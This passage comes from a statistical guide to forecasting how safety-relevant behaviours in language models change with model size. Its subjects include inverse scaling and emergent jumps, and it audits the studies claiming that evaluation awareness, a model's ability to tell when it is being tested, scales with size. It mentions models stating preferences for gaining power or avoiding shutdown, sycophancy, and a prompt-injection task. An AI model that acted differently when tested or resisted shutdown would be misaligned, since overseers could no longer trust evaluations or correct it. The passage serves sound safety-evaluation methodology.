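Fitting one bend takes at least seven sizes, with some on each side of it. Each segment needs at least two sizes well away from the bend to fix its slope, and only sizes close to the bend show how sharp it is. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, but a bend near 1B would leave only the 0.5B model below it. Even with a well-placed bend, seven sizes would leave only one degree of freedom, so the scatter would be almost unknown.

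The broken power law extrapolates well with enough data. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler curves on a public benchmark, fitting each to the smaller scales and testing it on larger ones. The broken power law had the lowest error on 69% of the 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks. The next best curve had the lowest error on 14% and 10%. Some forecasts reached more than ten times beyond the fitted data. Most of these tests varied the amount of training data, which researchers can set to any number of values, whereas a model family comes in a few fixed sizes. The extra flexibility also made predictions worse on some tasks. In one test on Caltech101 images, the broken power law had a typical error of 0.204 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.135 for a plain power law. Caballero and colleagues list the need for enough data points as a limitation.

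### A bend beyond the largest model

Caballero and colleagues also tested how close to a bend the data must come. They trained models on four-digit addition with training sets of different sizes, and averaged the results over more than 1,000 seeds at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. To extrapolate the curve accurately, they needed results from training sets as large as 720 examples, well past the bend. With simulated data that had no noise, they still needed points up to 415.

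Suppose a trend bends at 100B parameters and the largest measured model has 10B. Under the formula, the share of the change in slope that has taken place by 10B is only 0.001% if f₁ is 0.2, 1% if f₁ is 0.5, and 9% if the bend is very gradual, with f₁ = 1. The scatter in any safety measurement would hide effects of this size.

No fitting method can rule out a bend beyond the largest measured size, because two trends that agree at every measured size can still differ at larger ones. A confident forecast therefore needs some reason from outside the data to expect no bend. If there is a sharp bend inside the measured range, sizes well below it are often useless for extrapolation, so a team that finds one should count only the sizes above it when judging its forecast.

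### Checks for three to six sizes

With fewer than seven sizes, a team can still look for signs that a straight line is wrong. Canale recommends reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes next to the overall fit. In the invented example, the sizes are half a decade apart, so each slope is twice the difference between neighbouring logits:

| Step | 0.1B–0.32B | 0.32B–1B | 1B–3.2B | 3.2B–10B |
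|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, logits per decade | 0.76 | −0.17 | 1.15 | −0.12 |

A steady rise or fall in these slopes would suggest a bend. Here they alternate, which noise tends to cause, because a point that is too high raises the slope before it and lowers the one after it. With a scatter of 0.174, each slope has a standard error of 0.49, more than four times that of the overall slope, so one unusual step is weak evidence of a threshold.

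A more formal check adds a quadratic term to the line, so that y = A + Bx + Cx², with x the logarithm of size as before. The slope at any point is then B + 2Cx, and over two decades it changes by 4C. The standard test asks whether the interval for C excludes zero, with m − 3 degrees of freedom for m sizes. For evenly spaced sizes over two decades, the precision is poor:

| Sizes | Degrees of freedom | Half-width for the change in slope, in units of scatter per decade |
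|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 57 |
| 5 | 2 | 18 |
| 6 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 |

A fit to five sizes estimates the change in slope about nine times less precisely than the slope. In the invented example, the estimated change between 0.1B and 10B is −0.3 logits per decade, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 3.6. The slope is only 0.42, so the trend could reverse or become several times steeper within that range without the test detecting it. A finding of "no significant curvature" from five sizes is therefore very weak evidence about the trend's shape.

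The quadratic can test for bends, but it forecasts poorly. For the invented family, it predicts a rate of 25% at 100B, close to the straight line's 29%, but its prediction interval runs from 0.8% to 93%.

The third check is to refit the line without the smallest model, then without the smallest two. Small models are the most likely to follow a different trend, either because they can barely do the task or because their training was poorly tuned. In the invented example, the slope goes from 0.42 to 0.37 and then to 0.51, so it doesn't drift consistently in one direction. The last slope is fitted to only three sizes spanning a tenfold range, so its interval is extremely wide. As with the competence cut-off, the team should decide beforehand how many sizes it will drop.

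### Why small models can underpredict

A single safety score often combines several behaviours that grow at different rates, so a team has reason to expect the score's trend to bend upwards. Canale proved that a sum of power laws with positive coefficients curves upwards on log-log axes unless all the exponents are equal. The slope of the total at any size is the average of the separate exponents, weighted by each behaviour's share of the total. As size increases, the fastest-growing behaviour takes a larger share, which raises the average.

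Suppose red-teamers, who search models for failures, find two kinds. The first is common, and its count grows slowly with model size, as 90 × N^0.2, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second is rare in small models, but its count grows in proportion to size, as 10 × N. The team records only the total count.

| Size | 0.1B | 0.32B | 1B | 3.2B | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
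| First kind | 57 | 71 | 90 | 113 | 143 | 226 |
| Second kind | 1 | 3 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 75 | 100 | 145 | 243 | 1,226 |

A straight line fitted to the five smaller sizes on log-log axes has an exponent of 0.31 and an R² of 0.98. It predicts about 450 failures at 100B, with a 95% prediction interval of 270 to 740. The true total is 1,226, far above that interval. Because the data contain no noise, the error comes entirely from assuming that the trend is a straight line.

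Both simpler checks give a warning here. The slopes between neighbouring sizes rise steadily, from 0.22 to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.45. Dropping the smallest model raises the fitted exponent to 0.34, and dropping the smallest two raises it to 0.38. Extending the last step's slope of 0.45 gives a forecast of 680, which is better but still too low. Canale proves that, for any such sum, a power law fitted to the smaller sizes underpredicts the value at every larger size. The unknown floor is a special case, since a constant is a power law with an exponent of zero.

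The best remedy is to count each kind of failure separately and fit a trend to each. In this example, two lines would forecast the total exactly. This works only for kinds of failure that the team can detect and tell apart.

Canale's experiments on correcting Qwen2.5 models show a similar pattern. Besides sycophancy, they covered false answers and "stated dispositions", which are answers that favour things like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The exponents for the compute needed change when the fit leaves out the smaller models:

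| Sizes in the fit | False answers | Stated dispositions | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B–72B | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 3B–72B | 0.18 | 0.71 | – |
| 7B–72B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

The sycophancy figures include the two seeds that Canale added at 72B. All the exponents from the upper part of the range are higher than those from the full range, although the one for dispositions falls again when the 3B model is dropped. The quadratic test also found upward curvature for false answers (p = 0.02) and dispositions (p = 0.003), but only the result for dispositions remained significant after correction for five tests. From the quadratic fits, Canale estimated slopes at 72B of 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions. A slope of 1 means that the amount of correction needed grows in proportion to model size, so the low exponents for the full range may not apply to its largest models.

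The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Canale did not plan the refits in advance, and the four sizes from 7B up span only one decade. Over those sizes, the interval for false answers runs from 0.07 to 1.19. Some of the curvature may also come from a single model. The 0.5B model reached the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions, because it lost general ability during training. A high value at the smallest size flattens the full-range slope even without a mixture. When Canale repeated the dispositions test on five Qwen3 models, leaving out the smallest, which had never reached the target, raised the exponent from 0.30 to 0.85.

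Saturation can reverse the bias. A rate cannot pass 100%, and some failures disappear once models are capable enough. If models above 10B stopped making the second kind of error in the example, the true total at 100B would be 226, and the forecast of 450 would be about twice the true value. Falling slopes between neighbouring sizes are a sign of saturation. The direction of the bias depends on whether the components keep growing, and a team that doesn't know should allow for errors in either direction.

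### Trends that reversed

The best-documented reversals come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute covered five orders of magnitude. The organizers included models that entrants could not use, to guard against entries that exploited the quirks of one model family. On most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in the majority of families.

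In one winner, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt contains examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, followed by a bad bet that happened to win. Small models score near chance. Larger ones pick up the misleading pattern and judge the bet by its outcome, so they score below chance.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) soon found that much of the downward trend did not continue in larger models, although the evidence for it had been strong by the standards of this subject. They ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540B parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, still got worse with scale on four, and improved throughout on one.

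Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest ignore it and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. If they are right, a harmful trend is most likely to reverse when it depends on a mistake that a more capable model could detect. McKenzie and colleagues find it harder to predict what will happen when models are imitating bad patterns in their training data.

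The U-shapes found by Wei and colleagues are based on only four PaLM models, of 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B, and fitting a quadratic to four points leaves one degree of freedom. All six reversals come from the same four models, so anything unusual about the largest would affect every task. GPT-4 offers some independent support. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4, though McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 counts as part of the same series.

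On several of the U-shaped tasks, the 540B model still scored no better than the 1B model despite the recovery. The trend also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, the four tasks whose scores had kept falling became U-shaped or flat.

Performance can also improve with model size and then decline, as it did on the contest's Prompt Injection task, which requires a model to treat text as data even when the text contains an instruction. This pattern is more dangerous for safety work than the opposite one, because a team that had tested only the smaller models would have expected the problem to go away.

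Newer models do well on many of the prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports results on nine of them for Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a test of simple logic, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and on an algebra task with misleading examples. The study varied reasoning length, not model size, so it can't show whether larger models in the same family still do worse. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, although Claude Sonnet 4 lost some accuracy on Memo Trap, which asks for an unexpected ending to a famous phrase.

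### How often a simple trend holds

The prize tasks were chosen because they scaled badly, so they cannot show how common such trends are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at 46 ordinary language tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend.

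The 39% comes from tests of ability plotted against the model's training loss instead of its size, so it is not an estimate for safety behaviours. It is still a reason not to assume that trends are normally straight lines, especially since training loss usually gives more stable trends than size does.

The trend for a single task could also change with the details of the experiment. The three researchers compared ten tasks that two separate studies had used. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but showed one in the other study, which covered a wider range. A flat result may therefore only mean that the range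 tested was too narrow to show a trend.

In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues suggest that the irregularity arises because a finished model's behaviour depends on several stages of training, each with its own settings, so tuning problems add up. This applies at least as much to safety behaviours, which often depend on fine-tuning. Lourie and colleagues also note that better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

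### Jumps that come from the metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. This is the most worrying kind of bend for a safety team, because a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

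Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps are a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. Their argument is easiest to see with a task that has many steps. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a harmful task only if it gets 30 steps right in a row, and its error rate per step halves from each size to the next:

| Size | 0.1B | 0.32B | 1B | 3.2B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
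| Error rate per step | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Success on all 30 steps | 0.00002% | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 47% |

The per-step error follows a perfect power law with an exponent of −0.60. A team that recorded only complete successes in 200 attempts would probably see none at the two smallest sizes, then a sudden rise. If it stopped at 0.32B, it would have no trend to extrapolate, although the per-step error of the same models would give a good forecast.

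Pass marks can create a false threshold. A study that counts a model as "deceptive" when it lies in more than half of the tests will report a threshold even if the rate of lying rises smoothly. Researchers should therefore record a continuous measure wherever they can, such as the error per step or the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer.

There are two good replies to the mirage argument. First, complete success is often what matters. An agent that gets 29 of 30 steps right may do no harm, so the jump in the bottom row of the table is real for anyone exposed to the risk. A continuous metric makes the jump easier to foresee but no less important. Second, some jumps remain under a continuous metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found this in 8% of the test sets with the sharpest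 jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that better metrics smooth some jumps and leave others.

### Jumps that come from the seed

Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation for the jumps that remain. On some tasks, training runs that differ only in their seed fall into two groups, one that learns the skill and one that doesn't, with few runs in between. The chance that a run learns the skill can rise smoothly with model size, but a study with one seed per size will still show a jump when a run succeeds after the smaller models have failed.

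Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. As models grew, the most common score jumped sharply, while the average score, the share of successful runs and the average score among those runs mostly changed gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs first appeared. This was a real threshold, but it came at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. Runs still fell into successful and unsuccessful groups when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, so the metric alone had not created the two groups.

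A second experiment used Qwen2.5 models. Pretraining hundreds of language models would have taken too much compute, so the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model, then trained it further on text that included some multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times each for the 0.5B and 1.5B models. The 0.5B models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5B models scored around 25% or higher.

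Training only one seed per model size can give misleading results. Suppose a successful run misbehaves 60% of the time and any other run 2% of the time, and the chance of a successful run at five sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average rate of misbehaviour rises in a straight line, from 8% to 54%. With one seed per size, a study has a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck. It has a 41% chance of showing at least one fall in the rate between neighbouring sizes, which could be mistaken for a reversal. Zhao and colleagues found a real example of this in a counting task. The average score fell over part of the range as models grew, while the average among successful runs did not.

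It isn't clear how common such splits are in large models. The clearest evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks, and resetting two layers is only a rough substitute for a new pretraining run. But two results from earlier sections would fit the pattern. Two of the ten 410M Pythia runs failed, and one of Canale's three runs at 72B was costly.

A team can detect a split by running several seeds at the sizes on either side of an apparent jump. If half of all runs succeed at some size, three seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, and five seeds about 6% of the time. Where the seeds do split, the team should report the share of successful runs and the average among those runs, and forecast the two separately. The share is a rate, so the team can put it on the logit scale, but five seeds per size give only a rough estimate. A share of two in five has a 95% interval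 from about 5% to 85%.

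## Ruling out a trend made by noise or selection

When results from different random seeds fall into two groups, they can make a smooth change look like a jump. Worse, ordinary noise can produce a smooth trend when model size has no effect. This happens often with three or four sizes, and more often when researchers decide what to report after seeing the results.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose size has no effect on a behaviour, so the results at m sizes come in random order. Only two of the m! possible orders (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for three sizes) rise or fall at every step, so the chance of a steady trend is 2/m!.

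Noise alone can also produce a high R². With three points and normally distributed noise, R² exceeds 0.81 (a correlation of ±0.9) in 29% of cases.

| Sizes | Steady rise or fall | R² above 0.81 | Steady trends expected in 20 behaviours | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 29% | 6.7 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 10% | 1.7 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 0.3 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.06 | 5% |

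With four sizes, noise alone has an 8.3% chance of producing a perfect order, rising or falling, so a test that looks only at order can't reach the usual 5% level. Five sizes can reach it, but only if the order is perfect, because a single swap between neighbours raises the chance to 8.3%. If a team commits to a direction before measuring anything, these chances halve, and four sizes in perfect order are enough (4.2%).

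The five invented rates contain two swaps, and a random order would produce a trend at least this strong 23% of the time. The t formula gives about 3% for the same data. It is more sensitive because it uses the distances between the results, and both swaps are small.

Suppose the developer had measured 20 behaviours on these five models and reported only the one with the clearest trend. If none of the 20 depended on size, there would still be about a 47% chance that at least one looked as convincing as the invented example. This figure assumes that the behaviours are independent, which is unlikely when all the results come from the same few models. If one model is odd in some general way, many behaviours will show the same false trend, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real one.

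Researchers can remedy this by reporting every behaviour they measured, including those with no trend, so that readers know how many chances there were to find one. Wu and Wei did this for their probes, fitting each of six tasks in each of five model families. The probe's error fell with model size in all 30 fits.

### Picking the best layer for each model

A probe can read any of a language model's layers. Researchers commonly try every layer, keep the one with the highest AUROC and plot that value against model size. Some of that peak is due to chance, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how models represent true statements, warns that "the best of 29 layers looks good by chance".

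If a probe on one layer chosen in advance has no signal, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of √((a + b + 1) / (12ab)), where a and b are the numbers of items in the two groups. With 200 items in each group, the standard error is 0.029. The formula assumes a fixed probe tested on new items. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reran its whole procedure, including cross-validation, on features of pure noise and widened the standard error by a factor of 1.4 as a result.

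Searching over layers adds much more. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether four Polish models register that a name is familiar, using 42 famous and 42 invented names at a time. When the labels were shuffled and the best layer was chosen again after each shuffle, the top 5% of AUROCs started at 0.70 to 0.74. For a single layer chosen beforehand, they would start at about 0.60. With 400 items, the noise is less than half as large, so the threshold for the best layer would be near 0.60.

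A probe can also pick up differences between the two groups of items that are unrelated to what it is meant to measure. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) scored ten random directions in one layer of a model on 120 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which mixes test prompts with ordinary ones. Their AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10, about twice what sampling would give if the items were evenly split. A random direction is not chosen to detect tests, but it may respond to the length or topic of a prompt.

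Picking the best layer in each model can create an upward trend because larger models tend to have more layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck. If each layer's score were an independent draw with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 24 layers would average 0.69 and the best of 80 would average 0.74. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real difference is smaller, but it still adds an upward slope that averaging over more models will not remove.

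The best remedy is to choose the layer on different data from those used to score it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the best cross-validated AUROC on the training data, so the test sets don't affect the choice. Choosing the layer on separate data can lower the score substantially. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, it lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of the 36, an inner layer that had seemed to beat the model's output did worse than the output after this change.

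Probing every model at the same relative depth can itself create a slope, though it seems simpler. Manek found that the strongest signal moved from the last layers in small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to earlier ones in the largest. A probe fixed near the end would then lose accuracy as models grew, even if accuracy at the best layer stayed the same.

When a team has no spare data, it can shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* does 200 times. If the team does this at every model size, it can fit a line to the shuffled peaks to see how steep a slope the search alone can produce. Another option is to divide the significance level by the number of layers tried. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has detected missing information in a question, divides the 5% level by 49 layers, and its weakest main result, an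 AUROC of 0.686 on 423 items, still passes easily. This guards against a false finding that the signal exists in one model, but it doesn't correct a slope across several.

### Changing the sizes or the measure afterwards

If a behaviour has no trend with model size, results from five sizes will still rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time. If the researchers can drop any one size that spoils the pattern, the chance that the remaining four rise or fall steadily is 28%. If they can drop only the smallest or the largest, it is 15%. If they can drop any one size and also report the best-looking of three unrelated measures of the behaviour, the chance of a steady trend in four or more sizes is 63%. Researchers can do all this without being dishonest, because there is usually some plausible reason to distrust a particular model or measure.

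Wu and Wei's appendix shows how much the choice of sizes can matter even when the trend is real. They refitted the exponent for the probe's error to every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes:

| Neighbouring sizes in the fit | Lowest exponent | Highest exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| 7 (all) | −0.22 | −0.22 |

A careless or motivated author who reports only two model sizes could show either a steep fall in the error or a slight rise, depending on which two they choose. The choice of sizes makes little difference if they report four or more, with the largest at least about ten times the size of the smallest.

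Dropping a model family can likewise make noise look like a trend. If five families have no trend, the chance that all five fitted slopes point upwards is 1 in 32, or 3%. If the researchers may drop one family that disagrees, the chance that all the slopes they keep point upwards rises to 19%.

A team can prevent most of this by writing down its sizes, prompts, measure and reasons for exclusion before the main runs. If it later finds a good reason to exclude a model, it should apply the same rule to every model and show the fit with and without the exclusion. It should also use one prompt format and one measure at all sizes, or report all the alternatives, because choosing the best prompt separately for each model has the same flaw as choosing the best layer.

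### One line through several families

Researchers often combine model families because no single family has enough sizes. This is risky when some families supply the small models and others the large ones, because any difference between the families then looks like an effect of size.

Another invented example has two families. The first has models of 0.32B, 1B and 3.2B, all with an AUROC of 0.62. The second has models of 10B, 32B and 100B, all with 0.72. Size has no effect within either family, but a line through all six points rises by 0.05 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.09 and an R² of 0.77. Adding more families of the same two kinds would narrow the interval without correcting the slope.

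The usual remedy is to give each family its own level and estimate a common slope from the differences within families. For the two invented families, that slope is zero. A family with only one size contributes nothing to the slope. Families with at least four or five sizes should also get separate slopes, since a common slope can hide opposite trends.

A smoothed line through the pooled points makes the problem harder to see, because smoothing software bends the line to follow nearby points and can draw a plausible curve through almost any data. Unless the researchers also give a formula, readers have no slope to compare with other studies and no interval showing whether the slope could be zero. Wu and Wei avoid this by fitting a stated formula to each family separately. They also score each probe on 36,000 items, which keeps the sampling error of an AUROC to 0.003 or less.

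### Auditing the dispute over evaluation awareness

The disagreement over evaluation awareness involves most of these problems. Chaudhary and colleagues reported a power law, but Manek used nearly the same method and found no common law. Other researchers now repeat the power-law finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites it to support the statement that evaluation awareness "appears to scale with model size".

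Both studies used 203 synthetic prompts or prompt pairs about testing and deployment. At each layer of a model, the researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two conditions and used it as a direction. They then scored 400 SAD items, 200 of each kind, by how far the model's activity lay along that direction, and kept the layer with the best result. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other.

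Chaudhary and colleagues plot the absolute distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so 0.3 counts the same as 0.7. This is reasonable for a direction whose sign is arbitrary, but it means noise can only add to the score. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law can't continue indefinitely. The paper shows the trend as a smoothed line and gives no exponent.

The abstract gives the number of models as 15, but the paper names only ten outside the excluded Qwen family:

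| Family | Sizes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 0.27B–27B |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 8B and 70B |
| Phi-3 | 2 | – |
| GPT-OSS | 1 | 20B |

The other five may be Qwen models. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to estimate both a slope and the scatter around it, and its 27B model departs from the trend. Above 27B, the curve depends entirely on one Llama model.

The exclusion of Qwen is the weakest part of the study. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, a blog post by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues about the same work, has an abstract that still names Qwen and LLaMA as the families they planned to examine. In the paper, they say they left Qwen out partly because its developers had reportedly trained it on benchmark questions, and partly because its results were "inconsistent with other families". The second reason depends on the outcome, and a family that doesn't follow a law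 is the evidence needed to test it. To their credit, they did put the Qwen results in an appendix, but they kept the 27B Gemma model even though it also broke the pattern.

Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized the SAD items. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the 11 models could complete the rest with much accuracy, and Qwen did no better than the others. The items were also harder for every model to predict than a comparison set. These checks make simple memorization unlikely, although Manek notes that they can't rule out a more general familiarity with writing about AI tests.

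The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen2.5 is the only family that both tested, and both found no rise with size in it. Manek's other families were Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while the other study included Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Manek describes the earlier coverage as "typically one or two size checkpoints per family", which is true of three of the four families but not of Gemma 3, which had five sizes.

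### Refitting the published values

Manek's six Qwen2.5 AUROCs, from 0.5B to 32B, are 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754 and 0.730. The fitted slope is −0.01 AUROC per decade, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.08. The data show no clear trend, but they don't establish that the trend is flat. The slope for a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 over this range of sizes would be well within the interval.

The scatter around this line is 0.047. For an AUROC near 0.73 on 400 items, sampling accounts for about 0.025, and sampling alone would produce scatter this large less than 1% of the time. The rest must come from the choice of layer, quirks of individual models or a real bend in the trend. With only one pretrained model per size, we can't tell which. The drop from 3B to 7B is probably real for those two models, but it may have nothing to do with their size.

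For Gemma 2, the values are 0.756, 0.660 and 0.586, and the slope is −0.15. The t formula gives a narrow interval, from −0.18 to −0.12, because the three points lie within 0.002 of a straight line. Sampling error would normally scatter them far more, so they must have lined up partly by luck. Using the sampling error in place of the scatter widens the interval to between −0.21 and −0.09, but this still leaves out the other sources of scatter in the Qwen points. The 27B value of 0.586 is also close to what the best layer of a model with no signal might score.

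*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* provides a third set of results, using the same probing method and a subset of the same items. The last column of the table replaces each three-size family's own scatter with 0.047, the scatter from Manek's Qwen2.5 models.

| Family | Sizes | Slope per decade | 95% interval, own scatter | 95% interval, borrowed scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Manek) | 6 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 | – |
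| Gemma 2 (Manek) | 3 | −0.15 | −0.18 to −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.01 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 5 | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 | – |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 5 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.11 | – |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 3 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.29 |
| Gemma 3, raw | 3 | −0.06 | −0.70 to 0.59 | −0.23 to 0.11 |

Three points give an unreliable estimate of their own noise. The two Gemma 3 rows use the same sizes and method, but one interval is about twenty times wider than the other. With borrowed scatter, every interval in the table includes zero, but this result is borderline. If the scatter is estimated from all three Qwen series together, it drops to 0.039, and the intervals for the fall in Gemma 2 and the rise in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 both just exclude zero.

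The two studies contain five series with exactly three model sizes, including two for the older Qwen2 family. Two of the five rise or fall at every step. Chance alone would produce an average of about 1.7 such series, so the count gives no reason to believe that either trend is real.

The third study also shows that some of these peaks reproduce poorly. Manek's AUROC fell by almost 0.10 between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, but the third study's rose in both the raw and the instruction-tuned models. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, moved the best layer from 20 to 4 and raised the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.778. In the 12B instruction-tuned Gemma 3, the best layer scored 0.81 and the average layer 0.51. Such a gap could mean that the signal is concentrated in a few layers, or that the best layer scored high by chance.

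### What neither study establishes

Chaudhary and colleagues do not establish that evaluation awareness rises with size within any model family, because they report no slope or interval for individual families. Gemma 3 might well show a rise, and the results for the three instruction-tuned models in the third study suggest one.

Manek's results do not rule out a gentle rise common to all the families, or firmly establish that the families differ. The gap between the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 slopes is 0.14, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33 if both families have the same scatter as Qwen2.5. A common slope fitted to Manek's three families, with a separate level for each, is −0.05, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.04. The data do show that size predicts these scores badly. Manek is right that a smooth universal law has little support, but 11 models can justify concluding only that no law was found.

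It is also uncertain whether either study measured how much information a model has about being tested. In the third study, the averaging method reached an AUROC of 0.707 on the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma 2. A probe trained directly on SAD items reached 0.996 on held-out items, so the information was almost perfectly available. The lower score reflects how well a direction learned from 203 synthetic examples transfers to another dataset. A trend in that score could come from changes in how models arrange the information, even if every model has it. The better probe might show no trend because its scores could already be too close to the maximum.

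Gemma 3 is the obvious family for a decisive test because its five sizes span a hundredfold range. If the scatter stayed at 0.047, the interval for the slope would have a half-width of 0.09 AUROC per tenfold increase in size. The third study reports a rise of 0.07 for models' explicit answers about whether they are being tested. To detect a rise that small, the scatter would have to fall below 0.035, and even then the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Sampling error with 400 items already accounts for half of the variance that this limit allows. A better test would need perhaps 1,600 items, which would halve the sampling error, and a layer chosen for each model on separate data.

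## Deciding whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays flat

The Qwen2.5 results on evaluation awareness show no clear trend, but they don't rule one out, so neither "it scales" nor "it doesn't" describes them well. A team can avoid this problem by allowing a verdict of "undetermined" and deciding, before it sees any results, which intervals will lead to which verdict.

### Four verdicts and a margin

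The rule needs an equivalence margin, which is the steepest slope that would still count as flat. If the margin is δ, the verdict depends on where the interval for the slope lies:

- The effect grows if the whole interval is above δ.
- It shrinks if the whole interval is below −δ.
- It is flat if the whole interval is between −δ and δ.
- It is undetermined in all other cases.

A team that cares only about direction can set the margin to zero. It can then never reach a verdict of flat, because no interval is narrow enough to fit. Some examples, in logits per decade:

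| 95% interval for the slope | Verdict with a margin of zero | Verdict with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.60 | Grows | Grows |
| 0.07 to 0.77 (the invented example) | Grows | Undetermined |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Grows | Flat |
| −0.30 to 0.40 | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The hypothetical developer can therefore report that misbehaviour rises with model size between 0.1B and 10B but, if a slope must be at least 0.2 to matter, not that it rises fast enough to matter. With the same slope of 0.42, supporting that second claim would require scatter below 0.11, and the observed scatter is 0.174. A slope with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 is reliably different from zero but still counts as flat, because "flat" means too small to matter.

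### Why a non-significant slope is not a flat one

Suppose the developer measures a second behaviour on the same five models and finds a slope of 0.05, again with a scatter of 0.174. The 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.40, so the true slope could be almost as steep as the rise in the first behaviour. The data therefore don't show that the second behaviour stays the same, but many papers would report that size had no significant effect, and readers would take this to mean no change.

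Significance tests also make it easier for a bad study to find "no effect". If the true slope is 0.4, a study of five model sizes spanning a factor of 100, with a scatter of 0.174, gets a non-significant result about a third of the time. Doubling the scatter raises this to about three quarters. Using fewer questions increases the scatter, so a team that wanted to report a flat trend could get one that way.

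An equivalence test removes this advantage by assuming that the slope is outside the margin until the data show otherwise. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. For the second behaviour, with a margin of 0.2, it works like this:

1. Take the standard error of the slope, which is 0.110 as before.
2. Test whether the slope is above −0.2. The statistic is (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.110 = 2.27.
3. Test whether the slope is below 0.2. The statistic is (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.110 = 1.36.
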